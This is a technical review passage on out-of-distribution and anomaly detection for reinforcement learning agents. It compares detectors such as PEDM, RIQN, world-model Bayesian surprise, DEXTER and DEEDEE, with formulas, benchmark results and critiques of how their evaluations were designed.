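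Training an agent to cope with new conditions can make those conditions harder to detect, a problem Müller and colleagues call the generalization-detection dilemma. An agent often generalises better if it learns to ignore whatever doesn't affect its task. A car trained this way might ignore the signs of a forest fire beside the motorway. They wanted the agent to act sensibly in new conditions while the system still reports them as anomalous. This favours a detector separate from the agent's own network, which may have learned to discard evidence of the anomaly.

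They also listed practical requirements, including enough clean data, few false alarms, a short delay and a plan for responding to an alarm. The detector should not need rewards, because computing them after deployment is often infeasible. They suggested, among other approaches, comparing a learned model's predictions with the actual outcome, although they considered such models brittle. Tom Haider, who co-wrote the paper, published a detector of this type with other colleagues a year later.

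### Which changes should raise an alarm

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) defines OOD conditions through the Markov decision process, the formal description of a task's states, actions, dynamics, rewards and starting states. A semantic perturbation is any change to this process that shifts the dynamics. This includes faulty execution of a command but not corrupted observations.

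The definition needs to specify how large a change warrants an alarm, and Haider and colleagues considered two extremes. A minor perturbation should leave the policy's performance unchanged and require no alarm, while a severe one should reduce performance and trigger the detector. Like Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, they tied the need for an alarm to the policy's performance, but they kept harmless changes in the test. They acknowledged that the dynamics can also change drastically without affecting the reward, but left such cases out.

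### How PEDM works

Haider and colleagues recorded 50 clean episodes of a trained policy, using 45 to fit PEDM's dynamics model and five to set its alarm threshold. Episodes lasted between 150 and 1,000 steps depending on the task, so the training set held 6,750 to 45,000 transitions.

PEDM has five neural networks. Each takes the current state and action and outputs a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², for every number in the next state. If s′ is the value that occurred, the training loss for that number is, up to a constant:

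loss = ½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but increases the first term. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns which outcomes are hard to predict.

Each network starts from different random weights and trains on its own bootstrap sample. Each sample is drawn at random with replacement, N times from N transitions, so it contains about 63% of the transitions, some of them more than once.

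The same kind of ensemble had already worked well for planning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which uses the networks to simulate many possible action sequences. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Each network's variance represents randomness in the environment, and the differences between networks represent a lack of data. Errors build up in PETS because it predicts many steps ahead, whereas PEDM predicts only one step and then checks the result.

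For each transition, PEDM draws 200 samples from each network, giving 1,000 possible next states. If the state has D numbers, the error of sample j is:

dⱼ = (1/D) Σᵢ (predicted valueⱼᵢ − observed valueᵢ)²

The anomaly score is the smallest of these errors:

score = min(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₀₀₀)

Haider and colleagues also tried the maximum, median and mean, but the minimum worked best in all their tests. They reason that one accurate sample is enough to treat a transition as normal. Danesh and Fern's score instead averages over all the samples.

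In theory, using the minimum could fail with enough samples, because one would land close to almost any outcome and the score would approach zero even for anomalies. Haider and colleagues did not see this with 200 samples per network. The states in their tasks have between 5 and 23 numbers, and a single sample has to match all of them at once.

### Four tasks and five disturbances

The new benchmark uses four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: CartPole with a continuous force, HalfCheetah, and two robot-arm tasks called Reacher and Pusher. The policies came from TD3, a successor to DDPG. In each altered episode, one of these disturbances begins at a random step and lasts until the end:

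- The mass of every body part changes by a constant factor.
- The simulator multiplies each action by a constant.
- The simulator adds a constant to each action.
- Random noise alters each action.
- A constant external force acts on one body part, such as the pole or the cheetah's front foot.

Minor disturbances change the original values by 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%. Haider and colleagues adjusted the severe settings for each task so that they visibly affected the policy without making it fail completely.

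The study compared PEDM with RIQN and several general anomaly detectors. KNN (k-nearest neighbours) measures how far an observation lies from the closest ones in the clean data. LSTM is a recurrent network that predicts from past observations. KNN+ and LSTM+ also receive the actions, and KNN+ scores the whole transition, including the next state. The study left out UBOOD because that method works only with discrete actions, so PEDM was not compared directly with value-network uncertainty.

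The AUROCs for severe disturbances, averaged over the five types, were:

| Task | PEDM | RIQN | KNN | KNN+ | LSTM+ | Isolation forest | Gaussian density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Reacher | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

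PEDM's clearest lead is in CartPole. The policy there corrected most of the disturbances, and its return fell by only 2%, so the cart and pole mostly stayed in familiar states. PEDM could still detect that the pushes had unexpected results, which makes it sensitive to changed physics. However, its highest score came on the task where the policy's return changed least, and where an alarm therefore matters least under Haider and colleagues' definition.

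In HalfCheetah, KNN+ tied with PEDM, and plain KNN came within 0.01 of PEDM without any model of the dynamics. The disturbances probably pushed the robot into postures and speeds that were rare in the clean data, which a nearest-neighbour search can easily detect.

RIQN's low scores are surprising because it also measures prediction error. One reason may be that it predicts from observations alone, while PEDM also uses the action. The test may also have understated RIQN's performance, since Haider and colleagues could not reproduce Danesh and Fern's published results.

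### Why some scores fell below chance

With minor disturbances, PEDM's AUROC was near chance, at 0.47 to 0.58, which is acceptable for changes that hardly affect the policy. The other detectors scored 0.23 to 0.46 in CartPole and 0.23 to 0.44 in Pusher.

Haider and colleagues traced these low scores to the start of the episode. The robot moves from its initial position to a stable one and stays there, so the clean data contains few examples of the opening movement. Detectors based on how common a state is therefore give those steps high scores. Most of these steps come before the onset, so they count as clean and lower the AUROC. A score that fell steadily throughout every episode would get 1/6 here, or about 0.17, because it reverses the ranking of the step counter that reached 5/6 on Danesh and Fern's kind of test.

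The same problem affects the results for severe disturbances. In CartPole, KNN scored 0.27 with minor disturbances and 0.49 with severe ones, so it responded to the change, but from a very low starting point. Matched-time evaluation would probably narrow PEDM's lead there, but the published scores aren't enough to tell by how much. HalfCheetah seems to have little of this distortion, because the other detectors scored 0.47 to 0.50 with minor disturbances. It is also the task where PEDM had no lead over KNN+.

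### Results on sensor faults

Haider and colleagues also tested PEDM on Danesh and Fern's four sensor faults. PEDM's average AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across the seven environments, while RIQN's ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. PEDM scored higher than RIQN in three environments and lower in four.

The comparison was not controlled, because the RIQN scores came from the original publication. In six of the seven environments, the policy's return under faults was also lower in the PEDM tests than in the RIQN tests, possibly because the PEDM tests used stronger faults or less robust policies.

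PEDM detected Gaussian noise almost perfectly but did much worse on sensor drift, with AUROCs of 0.57 in CartPole and 0.63 in Walker2D. Haider and colleagues pointed out that drift hardly affected the policies, but that can't fully explain the low scores, because drift in Acrobot also left the return almost unchanged (−80 against −81) and PEDM still scored 1.00. PEDM's one-step horizon may also matter, since Danesh and Fern detected slow drift better with longer horizons.

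### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold differed between tasks. In CartPole, setting the threshold to the highest score on the clean validation data gave an F1 of 0.92, while setting it to the mean score gave 0.62. In HalfCheetah, the mean did better, with an F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.60 for the highest score. About half of the test steps were OOD, so a detector that flagged every step would get an F1 of about 0.67, beating the worse threshold in both tasks.

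HalfCheetah's five validation episodes contain 5,000 steps, compared with 750 or 1,000 in the other tasks. More steps give more chances for an unusually high score, so collecting more clean data raises the threshold, which would not happen with a fixed percentile of the clean scores. Mittag and colleagues used the same threshold rule for PEDM in OOD-RL-Bench, where it produced the delay of 297 steps.

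### Disagreement and prediction error

An ensemble of dynamics models can also produce a score without checking what happened next. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used the variance of the predictions to reward an agent for exploring. For B models, where f_b(s, a) is the prediction of model b and f̄(s, a) is the average prediction:

disagreement(s, a) = (1/B) Σ_b ‖f_b(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

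*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) explains that the predictions become more similar once the models have trained on data from a region. The formula does not contain the next state, so the agent can evaluate an action before taking it, which is useful for exploration.

This is a serious limitation for detecting a change in physics. Suppose the state is a single number, and five models predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 for the next step. The next state is 1.00 in the original environment and 1.40 in the changed one.

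| | Original environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Smallest squared error | 0 | 0.144 |

The models agree in both cases because they receive the same state and action. Disagreement can rise only after the change leads to an unfamiliar state or action. Prediction error can rise after one step if the change's effect is larger than the model's usual errors.

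PEDM's score is more complicated than the one in the table because it depends on random samples. If each network predicted a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the 1,000 samples would be around 1.17, and the score in the changed environment would be about 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.2, some samples would fall almost exactly on 1.40, and the score would be close to zero. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, so a large predicted variance could cause PEDM to miss a real fault.

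Haider and colleagues tested the two types of score on the same model. They replaced the minimum error with the variance of all the samples:

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Minimum error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Changing only the score took the ensemble from chance level to 0.96 in CartPole. This is strong evidence that an ensemble's performance depends on how its predictions are scored. The variance here is not pure disagreement, however, because it also includes the randomness that each network predicts:

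variance of the samples ≈ average σ² + variance of the five means

Haider and colleagues suggest that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in anomalous states. The HalfCheetah results support this. Plain KNN scored 0.92 there, so many of the states must have been unfamiliar, yet the variance scored only 0.70. In CartPole, the variance may have scored poorly simply because the states were familiar.

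The evidence that PEDM needs five networks is weaker. Haider and colleagues compared single networks with ensembles in one HalfCheetah scenario, where the ensemble of probabilistic networks did best. Mittag and colleagues later compared fifteen detectors and found that PEDM's average AUROC was only 0.006 higher than that of a single dynamics model.

### When prediction error is misleading

Prediction error can also be high when nothing has changed. Suppose the next state in the original environment is randomly either 0.6 or 1.4. Models that output a single value learn to predict the average, 1.0, so their disagreement is close to zero. But their squared error is 0.16 at every step, which is more than the error caused by the fault in the earlier example.

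This can happen even when the dynamics aren't random. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys, where each key's movement is extremely hard to predict. The impact of a walking robot's foot on the ground could also be hard to predict. Mittag and colleagues therefore call a large prediction error ambiguous, since it may come from an anomaly or from a model that never learned that part of the clean dynamics.

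PEDM's predicted variance helps prevent false alarms when outcomes are random, but it can also hide a change. In the example with two outcomes, its networks could learn a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Some of the 1,000 samples would then fall very close to each outcome, so the score would stay near zero on clean steps. It would also stay near zero if a fault made the next state 1.2 every time.

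The early benchmarks provided little evidence on this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chobanov, 2023) noted that research had concentrated on noise-free environments with deterministic transitions. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, to test another detector based on a transition model. It reported a low false-positive rate but described the evaluation as preliminary.

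Low prediction error doesn't guarantee that conditions are familiar either. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes a changed environment from a state that the agent rarely met in training, and argues that looking for changed transitions cannot identify the unfamiliar state as the cause. A lander far outside its usual area may fall as the model predicts, even though the policy has never learned to return from there. A detector that measures how common each state was in training could catch this case.

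## 2023 to 2025: detecting changes in image-based games and control tasks

PEDM compares between 5 and 23 numbers at each step. An agent that plays from the screen receives thousands of pixels, most of which don't affect its next move. A detector that averages prediction errors over the whole image could easily miss a small ball going the wrong way. A detector could instead estimate how probable each image is, but *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that models that do this can rate anomalous images as normal, because some of them capture correlations between pixels rather than the content of the scene.

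Of the detectors that came after the 2021 work on corrupted Pong frames, the most thoroughly tested uses a single model instead of an ensemble. It compresses each frame and then compares predictions in the compressed form.

### From frames to a latent state

A world model predicts what follows from a situation and an action. According to *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), Ha and Schmidhuber showed in 2018 that such a model could predict the images of a video game by working with a short code for each frame, called a latent state, instead of the frame's pixels.

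*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, first posted in 2023 and revised until 2025, builds its detector on DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. At each step, DreamerV2 uses the current frame x, a summary h of earlier frames and actions, and a latent state z made up of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values.

DreamerV2 produces two probability distributions over z. The prior, p(z | h), uses only the history, so it is a prediction made without the new frame. The posterior, p(z | h, x), uses the frame as well. Training penalises the gap between them, so they should nearly match in familiar conditions. The detector measures this gap as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

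KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(z) log(P(z) / Q(z))

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and large when P gives high probability to values that are unlikely under Q. When P is the posterior and Q is the prior, the divergence is called Bayesian surprise. Like PEDM's score, Bayesian surprise is a form of prediction error, because computing it requires the next frame.

### An alarm without a tuned threshold

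The detector raises an alarm when the surprise exceeds a limit that it recalculates at every step:

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] > KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

Here h₀ is an empty history. The first term on the right is the error of a guess made with neither history nor frame, and the second is the error of a guess made from the frame alone. The limit is therefore how much the frame alone reduces the error.

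Suppose one latent variable encodes whether a car in the game Freeway is on the left or right of the screen. The history gives a 90% probability that the car is now on the right, and the frame raises this to 95%, so the surprise is 0.02. If a blind guess gives 50% and the frame alone gives 80%, the limit is 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40, so there is no alarm. Then suppose the cars freeze. The history still gives 90% for the right, but the frame changes this to 95% for the left, and the surprise jumps to 1.99. If the frame alone gives 80% for the left, the limit is still 0.40, so the alarm goes off.

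An unfamiliar frame can also lower the limit. If a guess from the frame alone is worse than a blind guess, the limit is negative. A KL divergence can't be negative, so it always exceeds such a limit and triggers an alarm.

This rule avoids tuning a threshold for each task. By contrast, *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026), which compares imagined and observed latent states to detect displaced objects in real robot tasks, needed thresholds from 0.0002 to 0.0012 across three tasks. But the KL rule has no strict guarantee, and its paper notes that the inequality can fail for mathematical reasons when nothing has changed. The paper's AUROCs also measure the surprise alone, not how well the limit works.

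### Tests in games and simulated robots

The tests covered a MiniGrid maze with a locked door, four Atari games, and four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical systems. The agents saw only images, even in the control tasks. The changes included:

- a door that no longer opens, or movement commands that do the opposite, in MiniGrid
- cars that turn black, vanish or freeze in Freeway, and the loss of one arm in Boxing
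- noise, longer limbs, a heavier pole, and extra friction or joint damping in the control tasks

The noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 30. If pixels ran from 0 to 255, 30 roughly matches level 2 of the Gaussian noise in OOD-Pong, and 5 is about a quarter of level 1.

The study measured detection delay from the moment a change could first be observed. In one-armed Boxing, for example, this was when the agent first tried to use the disabled arm.

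One baseline was Danesh and Fern's RIQN detector with five networks. The other, PP-MARE, turns the prior and posterior back into images and averages their pixel differences. Both used settings tuned for each environment. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the average delay in steps.

| Change | Surprise | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, invisible cars | ≥ 0.99, ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99, 2.33 | 0.938, 2.87 |
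| Boxing, one arm disabled | 0.708, 52.6 | 0.605, 22.5 | 0.505, 347.5 |
| Seaquest, growing gravity | 0.949, 45.8 | 0.882, 24.1 | 0.390, 157.3 |
| Walker, much longer thigh | ≥ 0.99, ≤ 0.01 | 0.798, 7.16 | 0.715, 7.80 |
| Quadruped, high joint damping | 0.507, 112.9 | 0.415, 52.9 | 0.489, 103.0 |
| Walker, light noise | 0.573, 17.6 | 0.407, 50.9 | 0.883, 2.73 |

Surprise had a higher AUROC than RIQN on 31 of the 41 changes and a lower one on 8, and the two tied on the other 2 at 0.99 or above. The KL rule also had a lower false-positive rate, at most 1% in every unchanged environment, while RIQN's averaged 27.5% in the control tasks and 30.8% in Atari, and reached 52% in MiniGrid.

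In the cart-and-pole task, RIQN's false-positive rate was as high as 68%, so random alarms would give a detection delay of about 1.5 steps. Its delay of 1.66 steps and AUROC of 0.520 under high damping therefore don't show that it detected the damping.

The exception is light noise, where RIQN had the higher AUROC in all four control tasks, from 0.850 to at least 0.99, compared with 0.573 to 0.853 for surprise. The compression probably explains this. An encoder that discards irrelevant pixels may also discard faint noise, whereas RIQN works on the observation directly.

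Some of the physics changes were visible in a single image. A camera shows a longer thigh immediately, whereas an agent that receives only four numbers can't detect a longer pole at first. Extra joint damping doesn't show in a single image, and surprise detected it no better than chance in the quadruped.

These results show that a single model can beat five networks if its predictions suit the task, although the choice of model matters too. In Freeway, surprise had AUROCs of at least 0.985 with DreamerV2 but only 0.681 to 0.876 with a transformer-based world model. Whether ensembles work on images remains unsettled, because RIQN differs from the world model in what it predicts and how it raises an alarm, as well as in how many networks it uses. Danesh and Fern also built RIQN for sensor readings, and the study did not test several world models together.

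The detector can also react to features that are not part of the change. In one MiniGrid maze, the agent always started to the left of a door during training and had no reason to look back at it. When the agent started on the right, the detector flagged the back of the door. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

### Three suites of altered images and rules

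Researchers who study generalisation have built much larger collections of altered environments, which could also be used to test detectors. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) and *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) both change the appearance of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory.

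| Suite | What changes | Levels | Detector scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting Control Suite | Camera position, object colours, video background | 0 to 1 for each, either fixed for an episode or changing between frames | None known |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | Colours of the robot, floor and background, or a video background | Easy and hard versions of each | None known |
| HackAtari | Colours, game rules, level layouts, rewards | Separate variants with no common scale | Some, from the world-model study |

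All three suites were designed to measure the policy's return. The Distracting Control Suite would be especially useful for detection because its levels are continuous. Stone and colleagues trained agents without distractions and found the levels at which the best of them lost half their return. The return halved at a camera level of 0.2, which allows the viewing angle to shift by up to 18°, at a colour level of 0.6, or with a video background blended in at a weight below 0.1. Testing a detector at these levels would show whether it raises an alarm before or after the policy starts to fail.

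HackAtari has no such scale, but it can change a game partway through an episode, as the world-model study did after 100 steps of Freeway. The 2024 version had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*).

Many of these variations make the game easier, yet every type of agent that Blüml and colleagues tested did worse overall on the altered games. Pong shows why. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and trained agents learn to watch the paddle. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still after each return, the agent's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Human players scored about the same as before.

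### When a changed image needs no alarm

Replacing the background or the colours leaves the task intact, because the image still shows everything the policy needs. But a blur that erases the ball in Pong removes information the policy needs. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be above or below the paddle, and the blurred frame is the same in both cases. Any policy that acts on that frame alone will move in the correct direction at most half the time, however long it trains on blurred images.

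*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes a single-camera agent that ignores heavily corrupted frames and acts on its world model's predictions instead. In Pong, such an agent could use its memory of the ball's path to estimate where the ball is, but the estimate would become less reliable with every bounce.

Even when the task is intact, a particular policy may be unable to perform it. Hansen and Wang tested several methods on the harder colour changes, including their own, SODA, which trains the network to encode an image and an altered copy of it similarly. In a task where the agent has to catch a ball in a cup, a policy trained with SODA had an average return of 949, while one trained with CURL had 231. A detector therefore needs to raise an alarm about the new colours for the CURL policy, but probably not for the SODA policy.

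Researchers disagree on whether a detector should raise an alarm in the second case. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) wanted no alarm. They train a policy with a guaranteed bound on its performance in familiar conditions, and treat a violation of that bound as evidence of OOD conditions. Their detector ignores irrelevant changes and has guaranteed limits on its error rates, but it has to measure the robot's performance over a handful of trials, which may be too late if the first failure is a crash. Müller and colleagues wanted irrelevant changes reported too, which is sensible if someone reviews the reports later and the robot does not stop for each one.

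### Reporting return beside detection

A detection score alone can favour the wrong detector. Suppose a test has 50 episodes with new colours, which the policy handles, and 50 with a blur that makes it fail. Detector A flags all the colour episodes and 10 of the blurred ones. Detector B flags only the blurred episodes, and it flags all of them. A detects 60% of the changes and B detects 50%, but A misses 40 failures and B misses none.

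The Atari results suggest the same problem. The average scores of agents trained by Delfosse and colleagues fell from 31.4 to 24.6 in Freeway when all the cars were painted black, and from 90.9 to 1.9 in Boxing when one arm was disabled. Surprise had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for the black cars and 0.708 for the disabled arm, so the less harmful change was much easier to detect. But the scores and AUROCs come from different agents, so we can't tell from them how the two are related for any one policy.

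*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) trained a simulated walker to move from images and used a separate, frozen network to encode short runs of frames. Without an ensemble, a simple density model fitted to encodings of clean frames reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 when the torso was three to eight times its normal mass. But at three and five times the mass, the average return was below 27 out of 1,000, so the detector may mostly have been picking up that the robot could no longer walk.

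Zhao also tested milder changes with a simpler rule, which assigns each code to the nearest group average, either clean or heavy-torso:

| Change | Average return | Share treated as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Joint damping doubled | 975.5 | 99.6% |
| Friction setting of 0.2 | 934.9 | 98.9% |
| Motor gearing cut to 0.3 | 62.5 | 45.7% |
| Torso mass doubled | 40.1 | 29.8% |

The rule's lack of alarms in the first two rows is reasonable, because the returns show that the walker was barely affected. Without the returns, these rows would look like the rule's worst failures. The serious failure is with the weak motors, where the walker had almost stopped working and the rule still treated nearly half of its behaviour as clean.

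Return alone is also a poor measure of detection. Zollicoffer and colleagues used surprise to choose which sensors a simulated car should ignore, and the car kept more of its reward than the baselines did when up to five sensors failed. But they had also trained the agent to drive with sensors missing, so a high reward could mean either that it identified the broken sensors or that it could drive without the ones it ignored.

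## 2024 to 2025: correlated noise and cheaper detectors

PEDM evaluates each transition separately. This works well for independent noise, which takes a new value at every step and so keeps causing prediction errors. Nasvytis and colleagues objected in 2024 that many real faults persist from one step to the next, such as a smeared camera lens or a malfunctioning joint that disturbs a robot's movement. Each disturbance may be too small for a one-step detector to catch, but together they can strain the robot and lower its performance. An attacker could also exploit this by choosing disturbances that are correlated over time.

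The objection applies to the noise in earlier benchmarks but not to all of their sensor faults. Danesh and Fern's suite already included dead, miscalibrated and drifting sensors, whose errors persist over time. PEDM's AUROC of 0.57 on sensor drift in CartPole still supports the argument.

Nasvytis and colleagues also proposed common terms. A sensory anomaly changes only what the agent observes, while a semantic anomaly changes the dynamics. They adapted the terms from image classification, where a semantic shift affects the class labels and not just how the images look. Reinforcement learning has no class labels, so their definition uses the dynamics instead. Haider and colleagues had reserved "OOD" for changed dynamics, which left no name for the sensor faults in many earlier tests.

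### Noise that remembers its last value

The new test scenarios use an autoregressive process, in which each noise value depends on earlier ones. With one-step correlation, the noise n at time t is:

nₜ = φnₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is a fresh random number and φ sets how much of the previous value remains. At φ = 0, the noise values are independent. At φ = 0.95, the value Nasvytis and colleagues use in their illustration, the correlation between two noise values stays above one half until they are 14 steps apart. They also test two-step correlation, nₜ = φnₜ₋₂ + εₜ, where each value depends on the value two steps earlier.

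The noise enters the loop in three different places:

| Scenario | Where the noise enters | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ARTS (autoregressive time series) | The observation is a single number that consists only of noise | Baseline |
| ARNO (autoregressive noised observation) | The simulator computes the next state normally, then noise changes the reading | Sensory |
| ARNS (autoregressive noised state) | Noise changes the state before the simulator computes the next one | Semantic |

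In ARNO and ARNS, each policy trains with independent noise at one of three strengths, which lower its return by about 1%, 25% or 50%. At a random step in the test episode, the noise becomes correlated but keeps the same magnitude, so the detector has to detect a change in the noise's pattern.

### Why one step is not enough

Suppose the noise has variance V both before and after the change. With one-step correlation, the covariance of neighbouring values is φV, so the variance of the change from one step to the next is:

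Var(nₜ − nₜ₋₁) = V + V − 2φV = 2(1 − φ)V

If the noise has variance V, the variance of the jump from one step to the next is 2V for independent noise and 0.1V for correlated noise with φ = 0.95, which is 20 times smaller. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical jump is about 0.14 with independent noise and 0.03 with correlated noise.

A model trained on noise-free data predicts the next reading from the current one, which already contains the noise nₜ. If the state changes little in one step, the prediction keeps this noise, and the error is roughly nₜ₊₁ − nₜ. The error therefore has a twentieth of the variance under correlated noise that it has under independent noise, even though the readings are just as wrong.

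The scenarios of Nasvytis and colleagues are harder still. Their policies train with independent noise, so a detector fitted to the same conditions treats errors of about 2V as normal. One-step correlation makes the errors smaller, so a detector that flags high scores would become less likely to raise an alarm. With two-step correlation, neighbouring values are uncorrelated, so the variance of each change stays at 2V after the onset.

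The calculation is different in ARNS because the noise acts inside the transition. The prediction error is roughly nₜ itself, with variance V for all three kinds of noise. The kinds differ over longer periods. If the policy did not correct for the noise, the total displacement from ten disturbances would have variance 10V if they were independent and 85V if they had one-step correlation.

All of this assumes V stays the same. Since V = Var(ε) / (1 − φ²), keeping the variance of the fresh noise ε fixed instead would make V about ten times larger at φ = 0.95, and the test would be much easier. Nasvytis and colleagues hold the "magnitude" constant without specifying which variance they mean, but PEDM's results on ARTS suggest it was V.

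### How DEXTER uses a window

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues propose, looks at the last ten observations together. It processes each number in the observation separately:

1. The tsfresh library computes statistics of the ten values, such as their median, number of peaks, autocorrelation and frequency spectrum. *DEEDEE* puts the total at 794 features.
2. An isolation forest, fitted to windows from training conditions, turns these features into an anomaly score.
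3. The detector averages the scores over all the numbers in the observation.

An isolation forest consists of many random trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and cuts the data at a random point between that feature's smallest and largest values. Unusual windows end up alone after few cuts. For example, with values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0, the first cut has a 96% chance of isolating the 9.0. A short average path through the trees therefore gives a high anomaly score.

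DEXTER is an ensemble too, but it averages the trees' path lengths and does not measure how much the trees disagree. It does not use the agent's actions or predict the next state.

A variant called DEXTER+C feeds these scores into Page's original form of CUSUM, with the average clean score as the target and no allowance. The alarm threshold is meant to allow a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes. In the published algorithm, however, the running total can fall below zero during calibration but not during deployment, so it can climb higher in deployment than the calibration suggests. If clean scores varied independently around their average, this would raise the false-alarm rate to about 2%.

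### DEXTER against PEDM

Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER with PEDM and two changepoint detectors from statistics, one of which is OCD. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the noise levels and both kinds of correlation. The other changepoint detector had averages similar to OCD's except on ARTS, where it scored only 0.64.

| Scenario | DEXTER | PEDM | OCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
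| ARNO, CartPole | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| ARNO, Acrobot | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| ARNO, Reacher | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| ARNS, CartPole | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| ARNS, Reacher | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

PEDM's chance-level result on ARTS fits the assumption of equal overall variance. Past values of independent noise don't help predict the next one, so the best prediction is always the average, and the error of that prediction has variance V before and after the onset. PEDM would probably have detected noise with ten times the variance.

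The Reacher results also fit the calculation. With ARNO noise, PEDM scored 0.81 to 0.87 for one-step correlation but only 0.50 to 0.51 for two-step correlation. The higher results may come from prediction errors that became smaller, because Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. But PEDM with CUSUM raised its alarm after about 20 steps in the one-step case. That is hard to reconcile with falling anomaly scores, since the published CUSUM rule accumulates only high ones. Either the anomaly scores rose for some other reason or the program also checks for a fall.

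DEXTER+C usually detected changes much faster than PEDM+C, the CUSUM version of PEDM. On ARTS it took 20 steps for one-step correlation and 28 for two-step, while PEDM+C always reached the 200-step limit without an alarm. DEXTER+C did poorly on Reacher, where its average detection time for one-step ARNS noise was between 194 and 199 steps, so it must have missed nearly every change.

### A detector that gets worse as faults get stronger

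Nasvytis and colleagues also ran both detectors on the physics and action disturbances that Haider and colleagues had designed. Averaged over the five types, the AUROCs were:

| Task and severity | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, minor | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| CartPole, severe | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Reacher, minor | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Reacher, severe | 0.89 | 0.68 |

They concluded that DEXTER is better for minor disturbances and PEDM for severe ones, and suggested combining the two. They attributed DEXTER's weakness on severe disturbances to its need for a longer window. That need could explain why DEXTER trails PEDM, but not why its own scores fall when the disturbance gets stronger.

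Score drift during the episode is a more likely reason why DEXTER's average AUROC is higher for minor disturbances (0.75) than for severe ones (0.62). In Haider and colleagues' own CartPole tests, unusual-looking opening movements had already pushed several detectors' AUROC well below 0.5 on minor disturbances. If DEXTER's ordinary AUROC was 0.25 for minor disturbances and 0.38 for severe ones, the detector responded correctly to the stronger fault, but the two-sided convention, which subtracts values below 0.5 from 1, would reverse the order and give the averages in the table.

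If this is right, DEXTER's lead on minor disturbances is almost no evidence of better detection. Matched-time evaluation would test the explanation directly. Clean scores in the correlated-noise scenarios also come from before the onset, so drift could affect those results too. However, drift can't easily explain DEXTER's high scores on ARTS, because the noise there has no opening movement and doesn't depend on an agent.

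### Two features instead of 794

Computing hundreds of statistics at every step is slow. *DEEDEE* (2025) keeps DEXTER's ten-step window and isolation forests but uses only two features per sensor. The paper's abstract describes them as an episode-wise mean and a similarity to a training summary. The algorithm itself computes the mean of the ten-step window, and a similarity between the latest value and the other nine:

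similarity = s · exp(−D / σ²), where D = Σᵢ (x_latest − xᵢ)²

The similarity is highest when the latest value is close to the others. The researchers set s to 1.5 and tuned σ on 100 validation episodes. The choice of s shouldn't matter, because multiplying a feature by a constant doesn't change how an isolation forest divides the data.

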